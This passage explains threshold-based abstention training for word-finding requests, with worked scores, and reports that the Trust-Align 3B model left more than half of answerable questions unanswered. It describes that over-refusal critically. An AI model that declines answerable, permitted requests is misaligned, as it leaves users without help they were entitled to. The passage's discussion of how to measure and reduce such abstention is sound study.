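Abstention training should use a lower threshold for users who can judge the result. At a threshold of 0.1, an error loses only 0.11 points. In the earlier example, the single best word then scores 0.33 and the list of three scores 0.62, so the model should offer the list. A threshold of 0.9 would suit someone who needs a term for a contract and can't judge the candidates, and at that threshold the same list scores −1.16. Users rarely state a threshold, but they often reveal what they need with phrases such as "it's on the tip of my tongue" or "I need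 the correct legal term". The model can ask when the request doesn't make this clear.

This argument for guessing applies mainly to real words. The word a user has forgotten is nearly always one that other people use, so an invented word is very unlikely to be the right one. Penalizing invented words heavily therefore prevents few helpful guesses.

The objection is stronger against the training methods themselves. Trust-Align 3B left more than half of the answerable questions unanswered, and a chatbot that did the same when asked for words would leave many users without a word it could have found. Until training can separate the two kinds of query better, offering real words with their meanings and saying "I'm not sure" will often serve users better than not answering.
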